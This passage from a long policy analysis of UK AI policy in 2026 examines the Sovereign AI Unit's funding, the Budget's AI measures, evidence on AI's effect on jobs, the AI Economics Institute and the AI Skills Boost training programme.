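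Foreign companies promised far more in the same week. The American chipmaker AMD pledged up to £2 billion over five years, and Nebius, an Amsterdam-based cloud company, pledged about £1.7 billion for data centre capacity. These investments should make AI easier to run in Britain, but they do little to increase British ownership.

### What the 2026 Budget added

Healey's October Budget included more than £700 million for AI. HM Treasury had announced most of it four days earlier in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), and *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) covers the items that Healey held back until Budget day.

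| Measure | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | Includes a £100 million laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million extra | Testing and research on advanced AI |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Finding weaknesses in the systems that run critical infrastructure |
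| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | AI agents for cyber defence, with £25 million for British firms |
| Sovereign AI Unit | £60 million extra | More investment in British companies |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Detecting AI systems that operate outside their intended controls |
| Public service cyber security | £24 million | Protecting hospitals, schools and councils |

The package also included money for chip design in Edinburgh, an AI centre in Manchester and the AI Economics Institute. Kendall's successors allocated roughly two-thirds of the new money to defending the country from AI, nine months after she had presented the technology at Bloomberg mainly as an opportunity for companies.

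The Treasury put the unit's share at £60 million. A month later, when the Cabinet Office announced the investment in Agon, it put the addition at £140 million and did not explain the difference. The unit is to spend part of the money on a new field, "physical and industrial AI".

### £500 million against $194 billion

Kendall later put American venture investment in AI at $194 billion a year. The unit's original £500 million, which has to last for years, is worth about $675 million, or roughly 30 hours of American investment at that rate.

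Some of the £500 million may not be for buying shares. At the launch, DSIT mentioned a £282 million offer to support research and development, which probably includes the £100 million for contracts and the grants for datasets and laboratories. If the £282 million comes out of the £500 million, about £218 million remains for investment in companies.

Critics also think the unit supports companies at the wrong stage. Travers Smith's *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet* argues that Britain has had enough money for new companies and too little for those trying to grow. Gregory Mostyn, who runs the AI company Wexler, made the same point in UKTN's *UK’s sovereign AI fund is needed to avoid Trump-era mayhem* (2026), saying that Britain can't match American funding rounds of 500 million or more, so companies have to look for money in the United States. Kendall said something similar at Bloomberg, but an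 investment of up to £10 million doesn't solve the problem.

*UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that technology executives asked the government in September for £20 billion for sovereign AI. That would be only about 14% of one year's American venture investment. The Sovereign AI Unit accepts that Britain cannot outspend larger economies and proposes to concentrate on fields where the country is already strong. Given these figures, that is the right approach, and it makes the choice of companies very important.

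### Should the state pick companies?

If a chip designer leaves Bristol for Texas, the UK loses tax revenue, skilled jobs and perhaps a supplier its armed forces need. The government therefore has a reason to keep the company in the country that private investors, who look for profit, do not. It can also offer things that no venture firm has, such as a national supercomputer, and its early stake could persuade private investors to follow.

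The usual objection is that officials are bad at choosing winners. The unit has venture capitalists choose instead, and its defenders say that some failures are to be expected. EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* quotes one defender who could not guarantee that every company would succeed but was confident overall because AI's economic impact would be so large. A large impact does not justify that confidence, because most of the gains could go to companies the unit does not own.

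The Future Fund, an earlier state scheme, gives some idea of the risks. It lent to start-ups during the pandemic if private investors matched the money, and many of the loans later turned into shares. By 30 June 2026, 408 of its 1,197 investments had ended in insolvency, according to the British Business Bank's *Future Fund Portfolio Overview* (2026). Those companies had received £340 million of the £1,137 million lent. The Future Fund took any company that met its rules, so its losses are a poor guide to how well Ashman's committee will choose. But a third of a portfolio can fail within six years, and ministers will need to be patient when that happens to the Sovereign AI Unit's investments.

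A better objection is that the unit may be backing companies that would have grown in Britain anyway. Fractile had investors willing to put in hundreds of millions, so it is hard to see what another £10 million changed. Callosum and the companies using Isambard-AI are better tests of whether the unit's support makes a difference, because they are younger and computing power is a large part of their costs.

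It is unclear whether the unit's money will keep companies in Britain. The law firm Bristows noted in *State capital meets supercomputing* that some national funds require companies to keep their research in the country, and that the unit's terms were then unknown. The unit has since promised "market terms", which would not normally include such a condition. A 2021 law lets the government block foreign takeovers on national security grounds, but it does not stop founders from opening their next laboratory abroad.

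In another written answer, Narayan said that the government would judge value for money by whether the unit helps important AI companies to grow and stay in Britain, attracts private capital and strengthens the wider industry. These are sensible aims, but without targets or published investments the government could easily claim success. MPs have also asked whether the unit would support companies that train AI abroad on British copyrighted work without a licence. Westminster Brief's *Sovereign AI Fund* records that the unit's representatives would say only that companies must obey "applicable UK law", which leaves the question of training abroad open.

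### American suppliers

While Kendall promoted British AI, her government was relying on American companies for its own AI projects. Around the time of the speech, Anthropic was working free of charge on an AI assistant for gov.uk, which would first serve people looking for work. Meta had given $1 million to fund specialists building AI tools for public services. In July 2025, Kyle had signed a non-binding memorandum with OpenAI to look for uses of its models across government.

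Kendall answered at RUSI that public services needed the best technology. Buying it from abroad involves no contradiction if a department can change suppliers later. A job-seeker is better off with a good American assistant now than with a British one in five years. But free work hurts the companies the unit is trying to help, because a start-up can't undercut a rival that charges nothing, and the rival also learns what the department needs before any contract is advertised.

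The Budget increased this reliance. OpenAI and Anthropic are to give the new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for their models, more than the £165 million the government is spending on the whole biosecurity programme. HM Treasury called the credits a vote of confidence in British leadership. If the US government restricted the two companies' newest models again, the laboratory might be unable to spend the credits on the models it most needed.

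## Job losses and the Future of Work Unit

Kendall told her Bloomberg audience that AI would cost some people their jobs, and promised that the government would help them into new ones. She set up a Future of Work Unit to study the problem and organise the help. Researchers have found signs that British firms hired less for some well-paid work that AI could do, at least for a time, but little sign that AI has put large numbers of people out of work. The unit lasted less than five months as a separate body. The AI Economics Institute took over its research in June 2026, but the institute does not make policy, so individual departments again became responsible for organising the help.

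### "Some jobs will go"

Kendall said she wanted to "level with the public" that some jobs would go and others would take their place, as had happened with earlier technologies. She said people were already worried about entry-level posts for graduates in finance, business and law, and about jobs in hospitality and retail. She saw implications for a far wider range of work, including in the public sector, as robotics and AI came together. She did not say which of these jobs she herself expected to disappear, how many, or when.

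It was reasonable for Kendall not to give a number for job losses, because the available ones were poor. The best known comes from IPPR's *Up to 8 million UK jobs at risk from AI*, published in March 2024. Eight million is nearly a quarter of all jobs in Britain, but it is the highest figure in a range of scenarios, and in others wages and output rise a great deal. IPPR estimated that the generative AI of the time could affect 11% of the tasks people do at work, rising to 59% if companies built it more deeply into their systems, so the forecast depends mostly on what companies choose to do.

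Kendall gave four aims for the transition: to make sure that AI boosted jobs and growth, to help workers adapt, to protect communities from "the mistakes of past industrial change", and to build a fair and dignified future in which people got support to move into better jobs. She attached no measure to any of them. The third presumably refers to the closure of mines, steelworks and shipyards. A week later she told the Commons, in exchanges published by Westminster Brief, that AI would "displace jobs" and that Labour, unlike the Conservatives of the 1980s and 1990s, would never leave people to cope on their own.

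The comparison with the 1980s is limited. A pit closure visibly put a whole town out of work at once. The graduates Kendall mentioned are spread across many employers and may never get an offer, so nobody announces their loss and no local campaign forms around it.

### The unit and its panel

The Future of Work Unit was to produce the best evidence on AI and employment, in Britain and abroad, and to bring departments together behind "a plan of practical help and support". Kendall named the Department for Work and Pensions, the Department for Education, the business department and the Treasury. Bringing them together was much harder than producing the evidence, because between them they controlled benefits, colleges, employment law and the money to pay for help, while her own department controlled very little of this.

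The idea came from the Pissarides Review by the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW). IFOW co-director Anna Thomas explained the reasoning in the institute's *DSIT Announcement* (2026). She said the review had found that technological change at work varies hugely in pace, can be hidden, and cuts across departments.

A panel of outside experts was to guide the unit. Gresham College's *Professor Daniel Susskind advises Government’s new AI and Future of Work Unit* lists five members:

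- Daniel Susskind, an economist who has written widely on automation and holds a professorship at the college
- Diane Coyle, a Cambridge economist who works on how to measure the digital economy
- Abigail Gilbert, Thomas's fellow co-director at IFOW
- Naomi Weir of the CBI, which represents large employers
- Mike Clancy, general secretary of Prospect, a union for engineers, scientists and other professionals

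Kendall had said the Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 47 British unions that includes Prospect, would take part.

On the day of the speech the government published *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026). The assessment listed six groups of indicators that officials wanted to track, from the abilities of AI models to wages and tax receipts, and described them as still under development. Officials hoped to publish regular updates if the rest of government agreed. In February a minister told the Lords that the unit "monitors labour market impacts in real time", which made it sound more advanced than it was.

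### Exposure, vacancies and displacement

Much of the argument about AI and jobs comes from people treating three different measures as one.

Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or help with. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates that around 70% of British workers are in exposed occupations, compared with about 60% in the United States. The estimate reflects what AI could do, regardless of whether employers use it, and includes jobs that AI would probably improve. The IMF distinguishes these jobs by how much society would want a person to stay in charge, for instance because mistakes are serious or the work depends on personal responsibility.

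| Workers in each group | Britain | United States | Advanced economies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed, AI more likely to help | 35% | 30% | 26% |
| Exposed, AI more likely to replace | 32% | 30% | 32% |
| Little exposed | 33% | 41% | 42% |

Britain has exactly the average share of workers in the second row, whose jobs are at risk. All of its extra exposure is in the first row, so the 70% figure, quoted alone, makes the country sound more vulnerable than the IMF's breakdown suggests.

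Vacancies are the jobs that employers advertise. A firm may advertise fewer because AI now does the work of its trainees, because borrowing has become expensive, or because fewer of its staff are leaving. It can stop recruiting altogether without dismissing anyone.

Displacement means losing a job, or failing to get one, because of AI. To show this, a researcher must know that the employer used AI and estimate what would have happened without it. The TUC's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, a submission to a Commons committee, draws on recent work by the economists Alex Imas and Soumitra Shukla to explain why workers exposed to AI often keep their jobs. Automating one task can make the rest of a person's work more valuable. Jobs with many different core tasks, such as a lawyer's, are harder to automate than jobs with few, such as a lorry driver's.

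Job losses also depend on demand. Suppose AI lets each of ten solicitors handle 25% more cases. Eight could then do the work of ten, and two might lose their jobs. But if the firm cuts its prices and attracts 25% more clients, it needs all ten, and if it attracts 50% more, it needs twelve. The same applies to Kendall's own example of a primary school teacher she had met, who used AI for lesson planning and saved the equivalent of 30 days a year, about 15% of a teacher's working year in England. He spent the time on his pupils and his family, but a school short of money could use the same saving to employ fewer teachers.

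### What happened to entry-level hiring

The most detailed British study, a 2025 paper by Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London, compares occupations and firms more exposed to AI with those less exposed, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. According to the government's assessment, job adverts fell by 3.9% for each standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the average) of extra exposure. The fall became statistically significant after about seven months and then deepened. It was concentrated in highly paid occupations, with no significant change in low-paid ones.

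The TUC cites findings that firms with workforces highly exposed to AI cut total employment by 4.5% on average and junior posts by 5.8%, while average pay rose by more than £1,300. The TUC takes the pay figure as a sign that AI can raise the wages of the staff who remain. But some of the increase may simply reflect the loss of lower-paid junior staff. If a firm has five senior staff on £60,000 and five juniors on £30,000, average pay is £45,000. If one junior leaves and isn't replaced, the average rises to nearly £47,000 without anyone getting a pay rise.

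These are the strongest British results for the view that AI is making entry-level jobs harder to get. There are two reasons to doubt that AI was the main cause. The first is that only 12% of firms with ten or more employees used any AI technology in September 2023, so they could hardly have replaced many trainees by the middle of that year, seven months after ChatGPT's release. Some firms may still have held off recruiting because they expected to need fewer trainees.

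Interest rates are the other reason. The Bank of England raised its main rate from 0.1% to 5.25% between December 2021 and August 2023, and finance, technology and professional services are both sensitive to borrowing costs and highly exposed to AI. Economists at Yale's Budget Lab have made this argument about the United States. In Klein Teeselink's data, British job adverts returned to their original level after around 20 months, which would be the summer of 2024. The Bank first cut rates that August.

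Bloomberg's economists found much the same trend in vacancies, with the same turning point, although the two studies' headlines point in opposite directions. Bloomberg Law's *AI Wrongly Blamed for Britain’s Job Losses, Analysis Suggests* (2026) reported in June that vacancies in exposed roles were already falling before ChatGPT came out, fell further just afterwards, and have risen since the summer of 2024. Tax records show that several vulnerable sectors now employ more people than when ChatGPT came out.

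According to figures from the consultancy McKinsey, also in the government's assessment, adverts for jobs highly exposed to AI fell by 38% between 2022 and 2025, while adverts for the least exposed jobs fell by 21%. If adverts for the exposed jobs would have fallen by the same 21% without AI, then AI could explain at most 17 points of their decline, which is less than half, and interest rates probably account for some of those points.

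Employment figures measure displacement more directly than job adverts do. Pedro Serôdio, an economist at the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found no clear sign of large-scale displacement since generative AI became widely available, according to Workplace Insight's *AI has yet to have any significant impact on UK employment levels*. The think tank later repeated the analysis with official survey data up to March 2026. Its *Are we worrying about the wrong workers?* reports that exposed occupations had added a small number of jobs, while the least exposed, including bricklayers, scaffolders and refuse collectors, had lost between 2% and 4%.

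That is good evidence against mass displacement but much weaker evidence about graduates. An occupation can grow overall while employers hire fewer beginners, and there may be too few young workers for this to show in the total. In 2024 the number of 16- to 24-year-olds working in computer programming in Britain fell by 44%. Officials warned against attributing this to AI, and one year's change in a small group is unreliable, but we would expect such a fall if AI were replacing junior programmers.

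Foreign studies also disagree about young workers. American researchers using payroll data found that employment among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13%, while it held steady or grew in less exposed ones. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no measurable effect on pay or hours, even among people who used AI heavily every day, and no change in job creation or job cuts at workplaces that had adopted it. Their study is the better test of displacement because they could observe which workplaces had adopted AI rather than relying on exposure, but it dates from 2025.

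AI has probably not caused the job losses so far in hospitality, one of the industries Kendall named. Hospitality accounted for 53% of British job losses between October 2024 and August 2025, but few of its tasks are exposed to AI. The April 2025 rises in employers' National Insurance and the minimum wage are a more likely cause.

Workers report more harm from AI than employment statistics show. IPPR (2026) published a survey in May in which one in 25 workers said they had already lost a job because of AI. Across a workforce of about 34 million, that would be well over a million people, which is hard to reconcile with rising employment in occupations exposed to AI. Many of them may have found other work, and employers may have blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway. In the same survey, one in five said AI was making their job worse, which employment figures do not measure.

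AI can also make it much harder for a graduate to find a job, even if the number of vacancies stays the same. One peer told the Lords that applicants were using AI to send out so many applications that some posts drew tens of thousands, and that employers were then using AI to sift them.

On balance, hiring for exposed and well-paid work dipped between 2023 and 2024, and AI may have contributed. Nobody has shown large-scale displacement in Britain. All these studies cover a period when models were weaker and few firms used them intensively, so they provide little evidence about 2027.

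### The AI Economics Institute

In her Mais Lecture in March 2026, Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, announced a new institute to track AI's effects on productivity and jobs, as AJ Bell's *Reeves tells AI entrepreneurs to come to UK amid new institute* reported. The institute opened on 8 June as a joint body of the Treasury and DSIT, and absorbed the Future of Work Unit and its research programme. Since DSIT closed, the prime minister's office and the Treasury have shared responsibility for the institute.

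The chair is Simon Johnson, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a former chief economist of the IMF. In *Power and Progress* (2023), Johnson and Daron Acemoglu argued that workers have shared in the gains from new technology only when they had enough power to insist on it, a view sympathetic to unions.

In *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), the institute treats exposure estimates as weak evidence and wants to find out where firms actually use AI and how deeply. It plans to combine official surveys and administrative records with private data on AI use, keep up-to-date indicators for other departments, and do its own studies of what happens to workers. It will then build models that connect assumptions about AI's progress to output, wages and the public finances. If tax records could be linked to reliable information about which employers use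 AI, researchers could compare workers at those firms with similar workers elsewhere, much as the Danish study did. But the institute has so far said only that it will explore with the tax authority what data it could get.

Companies provide the private data voluntarily. The institute inherited the unit's existing arrangement with LinkedIn. The UK government also published a list of 33 organisations that had agreed to share information about how they use AI at work. The list includes many banks and technology companies and a large law firm, Linklaters, so it should provide some evidence about the graduate jobs Kendall mentioned. It has no supermarket, hotel or restaurant chain, and no hospital or council. Many of its members, including Microsoft, Salesforce and Oracle, sell AI and have a reason to present its effects favourably.

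Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft signed a separate joint statement, printed in *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026). No official survey can match these companies' view of which tasks people give to AI. They committed to "close collaboration", to sharing insights about AI use in Britain, and to a working group the government would set up by the end of June. The statement does not specify any dataset they must hand over.

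In *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs*, Goodger and Wierzbicka (2026) want the European Union to copy the institute but doubt that voluntary sharing is enough. They argue that the law should require AI companies to give researchers access, so that somebody can check what firms say about their own use. They report that experts at a Brussels workshop chose four things to watch: junior vacancies, exposure and adoption by occupation, changes in how firms are organised, and workers' share of national income. The British institute has research questions on most of these, though its prospectus does not single out junior vacancies.

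At the October Budget the economics institute received £23 million, about a fifth as much as the AI Security Institute received in extra money. HM Treasury had promised £10 million a year for work on how AI will reshape jobs and industry. If the £23 million is part of that promise, it will last a little over two years. Healey also plans to let other G7 countries work with the institute by sharing evidence, according to *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*.

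The two papers the institute issued at its launch set out its questions and contain no findings. They also state that it is "not a policy-setting body", which is sensible because researchers are more credible when they have no policy to defend. But the old unit was also supposed to bring departments together behind a plan of practical help. The institute will keep up the unit's contacts with unions and businesses, but its two functions are gathering evidence and building models, and the launch papers do not mention the plan.

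### A test of faster displacement

In February a Labour peer asked the government to stress-test its assumptions about AI and jobs, in an exchange published by Westminster Brief. The minister had just said that the government was "planning for all possible outcomes". The peer said ministers did not appear to have tested a scenario in which AI removed jobs much faster than it created them, and mentioned estimates of a net loss of around 8% of employment, without naming a source. In reply, the minister cited the training target and the evidence that the unit would gather, but did not agree to a test.

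Such a test would be useful even if the scenario is unlikely, just as banks have to show that they could survive a severe recession. The state raises much of its revenue from wages and pays benefits to people without them, so rapid displacement would reduce its revenue and increase its spending. The TUC notes that the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, warned in March 2026 that advanced technology could reduce workers' share of income and shrink the tax base. Outside government, researchers at the Tony Blair Institute have already modelled four possible futures for the transition, according to PoliticsHome. Carsten Jung of IPPR told the same magazine that new jobs might arrive eventually, but the period in between could be "quite brutal for some people".

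The institute's prospectus partly meets the request. In it, the institute promises short-, medium- and long-term scenarios, drawing on the Bank of England and the AI Security Institute, and says these should cover different ways the economy might adjust as well as different speeds of adoption. They could include the peer's scenario, although the prospectus does not commit the institute to it.

By November ministers were still emphasising AI's present effect on jobs. *Employment* (Fookes and Western, 2026) records a written question from the Labour MP Catherine Fookes and the answer from Andrew Western, a minister at the Department for Work and Pensions. Western wrote that there was "little evidence that employers are replacing workers with AI today", but that the government was monitoring for trends it expected in future.

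This is a fair statement about displacement, but Fookes had asked about the number of entry-level opportunities, which can shrink without an employer replacing anyone. Western mentioned the institute and its funding but cited no research from it or anyone else. Fookes had also asked what discussions ministers had held on the subject, and Western did not describe any.

Western's answer also gives little reassurance about timing. In January officials noted that the length of tasks AI could complete alone in fields such as coding was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it would have grown about two and a half times by the day Western replied. Evidence on jobs arrives much more slowly, and the latest survey data in the Centre for British Progress study ended in March. If displacement speeds up, it will appear in the statistics only after many people have lost their jobs, which is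 the best argument for testing the scenario beforehand.

### Workers' say, retraining and income

The TUC does not expect a rapid collapse in employment. It thinks AI will hurt some groups more than others, especially young people, women and workers outside the richest regions, and that the outcome depends on who controls how employers introduce it. IPPR takes a similar view. Their main proposals on three questions stand beside what the government had offered by November 2026:

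| | TUC | IPPR | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' say | Extend the legal right to collective bargaining to new technology; workplace AI impact assessments | A legal duty to disclose the use of AI and consult workers and unions | A statement in June that workers "can have a say"; a prize for organisations that use AI to help staff |
| Retraining | More spending by employers; a bigger role for unions in AI training | A levy to fund retraining and worker representation | Free AI courses, apprenticeships and job placements |
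| Income and security | Stronger benefits for people between jobs, in the longer term | "Portable benefits" that workers can spend on training or legal help | No new income support in the June package or Western's answer |

Employers' organisations backed AI adoption. At the June summit the CBI was leading a taskforce on how to speed up adoption, and techUK was bringing trade associations together to share good practice and point out obstacles. The companies on the government's list agreed to share how they were supporting their staff. All of this was voluntary, as was everything the government asked of employers that day.

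The government took up the parts of the unions' programme that put little burden on employers. It gave the unions a place on the expert panel and at the summit, accepted in principle that workers should have a say, and made training its main response. It did not adopt the bargaining right, duty to consult or levy that the unions had proposed.

The case for a duty to consult workers is stronger than the government's caution implies. Half of the workers in IPPR's survey said they had no say in decisions about AI at work, and the TUC argues that staff often know better than managers which tasks a tool will get wrong. If so, consulting them should help the government get the adoption it wants, though it would also take time and burden small firms. IPPR's duty would cover workers whether or not they belonged to a union, whereas collective bargaining, which the TUC prefers, would miss most people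 in the exposed occupations because only about one in eight private-sector employees is a union member.

Income support is the least developed part of every plan. The TUC leaves better benefits to the longer term, and IPPR's portable benefits would help people retrain or challenge an employer but would not cover their living costs. This may not matter much if the transition is gradual, but in the scenario the Labour peer wanted tested, it would matter more than anything else on the list, because a course is of limited use to someone who cannot afford to take time out for it.

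Consultation and bargaining also protect people who already have a job, while the best evidence of harm so far concerns people who never got one. The measures most relevant to that second group are the apprenticeships and the AI placements under the government's Jobs Guarantee, both of which Western described as still in development. The government also expects data centres that receive its help to offer young people apprenticeships and training. Western did not say how many places any of these schemes would provide.

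## The plan to train 10 million workers in AI skills

Training was the main practical help Kendall offered to workers worried about AI. She promised free courses for every adult and raised the government's target to 10 million workers by 2030. The programme is ahead of schedule according to the published totals, but these are totals of courses rather than people, and they don't show what anyone learned. The government also has schemes that teach AI in more depth, but they are far smaller.

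### The target and who pays

The government runs the programme, AI Skills Boost, with a group of technology companies. Kendall's new target of 10 million workers is nearly a third of the UK workforce. PwC UK (2026), the consultancy that designed the programme's website, still cited the original target of 7.5 million in its press release on the day of the speech.

At least 2 million of the 10 million trainees are to come from small and medium-sized firms. This minimum of a fifth is low, given that these firms employ about half of British workers and use AI less than large companies do.

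Narayan told MPs in April 2026 that the companies deliver the courses at no cost to the government, according to an answer republished by Parallel Parliament. The companies also keep the count towards the 10 million target.

The UK government kept the target after DSIT, the department that set it, closed. A month later, in August, the government's *Barnsley residents to get practical AI training* repeated the promise to train 10 million workers by 2030.

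### Earning the badge

Learners start by opening an account on the AI Skills Hub, a free website, and filling in a learning profile. The hub is mainly a directory of hundreds of courses, which are on the companies' own websites. The shortest take less than 20 minutes and teach people to use AI for everyday tasks such as drafting text. When the hub relaunched in January, only 14 courses led to the government's virtual "AI foundations" badge, according to techUK. Anyone who completes one of the 14 can put the badge on a CV or a social media profile.

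Skills England, the agency that advises on what training the country needs, checked the 14 courses against a benchmark it had written with industry experts. The UK government's blog post on the benchmark lists four of the skills:

- understanding the risks and consequences of using AI
- writing prompts and adjusting the settings of generative AI tools
- using simple AI dashboards to spot trends in data
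- automating routine tasks

The full benchmark apparently has six parts, since Enterprise Nation (2026), a network of small businesses that joined the programme in June, told its members that a course must cover "all six core skill areas" to earn them the badge. A 20-minute course that covered all six would spend little more than three minutes on each. That is long enough to show a nervous beginner what a chatbot can do, which has some value when so few workers feel confident using AI, but it leaves hardly any time to practise. An employer who sees the badge on a CV can assume little more than that the applicant has finished an introduction.

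### Courses are not people

Kendall's target is to train 10 million workers by the end of 2030, but ministers have reported progress by the number of courses completed. Eleven companies reported 1,001,147 completed courses between June 2025 and January 2026, or about 130,000 a month. Reaching 10 million courses by the end of 2030 would take another 9 million, or about 150,000 a month.

The pace then increased. The latest total, which Kendall announced at the AI Adoption Summit in June, is 1.7 million courses by April 2026. That implies about 230,000 a month since January. At that rate, the total would pass 10 million courses in the spring of 2029. Some of the increase in pace may have come from the 13 partners that joined in January, including the NHS.

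These calculations assume that each person completes only one course. If the average learner completes two, the programme needs 20 million completions, which would require about 330,000 a month from April onwards. Many people probably do take more than one, since the hub encourages them to continue after the first.

The total also includes much training that has little to do with free beginners' courses. In its explainer on the programme, the UK government counted every AI course the companies had delivered to their customers and their own staff, up to advanced training for machine learning engineers. It also counted courses from One Big Thing, a yearly training scheme for civil servants. The Civil Service employs more than half a million people, so this scheme alone could account for a large part of the first million. DSIT would not publish figures for each company or course, saying they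 were commercially sensitive.

Some of this training, such as a bank teaching its analysts machine learning, would have happened without a national target. In the UK government's press release for the speech, the head of Microsoft UK said the company had already trained more than 1.5 million people in AI in Britain. That is more than the whole programme had counted by then, although Microsoft's figure may go back further. A better measure of the programme would be how many extra people have learned something, but the government cannot work that out from completed courses.

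DSIT could have answered most of these doubts without revealing any company's commercial information. It could have combined the 11 companies' figures and split the total between staff and customers, or between courses of under an hour and longer ones. An estimate of how many different people had taken part would have been better still.

### Who uses the hub

PwC reported that after seven months, just over 2,000 people had registered on the government's online hub and started learning. The companies counted a million completed courses over almost the same period, so hardly any of the people who took them can have come through the hub.

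The January publicity helped registrations a great deal. Baroness Lloyd, a minister, told the Lords that 55,952 learners had registered by 19 March (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). DSIT told an MP that the number had reached 65,965 by 24 April (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). About 1,100 people a day registered in the seven weeks after the speech, but fewer than 300 a day in the next five. Even if everyone registered by 24 April had completed all 14 badge courses, the total would be about 920,000 completions, little more than half of the 1.7 million.

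The MP had asked how DSIT tracked the number of individuals taking courses, but the department did not describe a method. The peer had asked how many users had completed a course through the hub and how many belonged to groups with poor access to technology, but Lloyd gave neither figure. She did promise a fuller evaluation that would give much better evidence than a count of courses, with surveys of whether people's skills and job prospects had improved and measures of time and money saved at work.

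### What critics found in the catalogue

The collection beyond the 14 badge courses was much less impressive. FE Week, a newspaper for the further education sector, reviewed more than 590 listings in the week of the launch. About 60% charged a fee, according to Patel (2026), in *AI Skills Hub risks ‘copy and paste of past failure’*. Microsoft, Google and Amazon charged for only four of their 137 courses, so roughly three-quarters of other providers' courses cost money, and the three American companies supplied more than half of the free ones.

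Among the other listings, The Telegraph found courses that no longer existed, some more than 20 years old and some that required people to attend workshops in rural Canada, according to evinfo.info's *The new UK AI Skills Hub essentially provides links to advertisements*. The Conservatives called the site "embarrassing".

One course on intellectual property introduced learners to "fair use", an American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. British law has narrower exceptions, so a small firm that relied on the course could have infringed copyright. Lovelace reported in *UK government is embroiled in controversy over flagship AI training hub* that VinciWorks, which made the course, said it had never intended it for a British audience and accused DSIT of using it "without permission".

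Content Design London's *The public deserves services that are useful, usable and safe* found that the site failed basic accessibility standards, had no clear purpose and was confusing to navigate. PwC acknowledged that the site did not fully meet the standards, according to Slashdot's *The UK Paid $5.65 Million For a Bookmarks Site*. Poor accessibility is a serious fault in a programme meant for every adult, because disabled people are among those most at risk of missing out on AI training.

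Much of the anger was about the price. Contracts Finder (2025), the official register of government contracts, records an award of £4,148,645 for work from December 2024 to March 2026. Critics said the government had paid this for a page of links, which is a little unfair to PwC because the contract also covered research, help for businesses and publicity, and the firm had held more than 65 events around the country by January. But the contract began six months before Starmer announced the training target, and PwC had few registrations to show for the first year. By late April, the contract had cost about £63 per registered learner.

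In the UK government's launch press release, Phil Smith, who chairs Skills England, had said that his agency worked quickly with the companies to make sure the chosen courses had the quality employers needed. His assurance covered only the 14 badge courses. The worst examples came from the hundreds of others, which the government advertised on the same site, apparently without checking them properly. Lloyd said in April that the contract paid for gathering feedback to improve the hub, but did not mention correcting or removing any course.

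### The skills toolkit of 2020

The closest precedent, the Department for Education's "skills toolkit", is not encouraging. In 2020 the department spent more than £1 million on the website, which directed people to free courses in number and computer skills during the pandemic. FE Week later found that the department had counted visits to web pages as registrations, and some people as completing a course after they had looked at a resource for three minutes. Ministers had given Parliament misleading figures. The statistics regulator raised concerns, the department stopped publishing the data for a time, and the site closed after two years.

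Sue Pember of HOLEX, a network of adult education providers, concluded that take-up and results matter more than headline registrations. Nobody has shown that the AI companies count their courses as loosely as the department did. But journalists exposed the earlier failure by finding out how officials had counted, and DSIT's decision to withhold the breakdown makes a similar check much harder now.

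### Lessons from the companies that sell the tools

The 14 badge courses came almost entirely from American companies. The New Statesman's columnist found one exception, but *The UK government's AI skills programme betrays UK workers*, an article in Computer Weekly by a group of academics and campaigners, counted none. The difference may be Accenture, which has its headquarters in Dublin but does much of its business in the United States. The group thought Kendall contradicted herself by warning against depending on other countries for AI and then sending workers to learn from foreign suppliers about their own products.

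Most British offices already use American software, and someone whose employer has bought Microsoft's assistant needs to know how to use it. Many of the skills also transfer from one chatbot to another. A 20-minute course probably does little damage to sovereignty compared with a hospital's cloud contract. The commercial influence on what people learn is a bigger worry, because a company that wants new customers has little reason to teach them when a cheaper tool would do or when not to use AI.

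Several members of the group developed this point in a second article, *The Real Cost of the UK's 'Free AI Training for All'* (Carmi, Duarte and colleagues, 2026). They want the government to fund "critical AI literacy" through local and independent organisations, so that people learn their rights, how to negotiate over AI at work, and how to decide whether to use it at all. Skills England's benchmark includes risks and consequences, so the courses cannot ignore these matters completely. But a worker whose manager has just introduced an AI system to monitor performance would get more from an hour of training on employment rights than from an hour on prompts.

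The group had written to the government about this in July 2025, six months before the speech. It says two departments agreed to meet and then withdrew the offer.

Others worried that the training would be too shallow. IPPR objected that workers need judgement and critical thinking as well as the ability to prompt a chatbot. The CIPD, the professional body for human resources managers, thought the plan might fall short if it relied too heavily on introductory courses. Learning People's *Free training courses will not be enough* makes a similar point and calls for training specific to each job, though the company sells courses and would benefit from the change.

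### Bigger than the Open University?

The press release called AI Skills Boost the biggest targeted training programme since Harold Wilson's government started the Open University, which offers degrees by distance learning. Kendall repeated the comparison in June. A note at the end of the release bases the comparison on the about 2 million people who have Open University degrees and the 10 million workers the programme aims to reach.

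Comparing the programme with the Open University means comparing a target with an achievement, and courses that may take only 20 minutes with degrees. An honours degree at the Open University takes about 3,600 hours of study. Ten million 20-minute courses would total 3.3 million hours, or roughly 930 degrees. Many of the courses are longer, but even if they averaged two hours, the total would equal fewer than 6,000 degrees. The programme could therefore be the biggest since the 1960s by number of people and still provide very little learning in total.

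DSIT's estimate of the training's benefit was fairly cautious. The average British worker produces about £77,000 of output a year. DSIT assumed that training would raise this by 1%, or £770, and multiplied by 10 million people to get a little over £7.5 billion a year. It called the result highly uncertain. The estimate assumes the same gain for someone who took a 20-minute course as for someone who retrained as an engineer. The press release instead used £140 billion, nearly 20 times as much, which is what DSIT thought AI adoption as a whole might add.

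DSIT also cited IMF research that found British workers with AI skills earn 7.5% to 8% more than others in the same occupation. These workers probably have much more expertise than a short course can give, and some might have earned more anyway.

### TechLocal and the new apprenticeship

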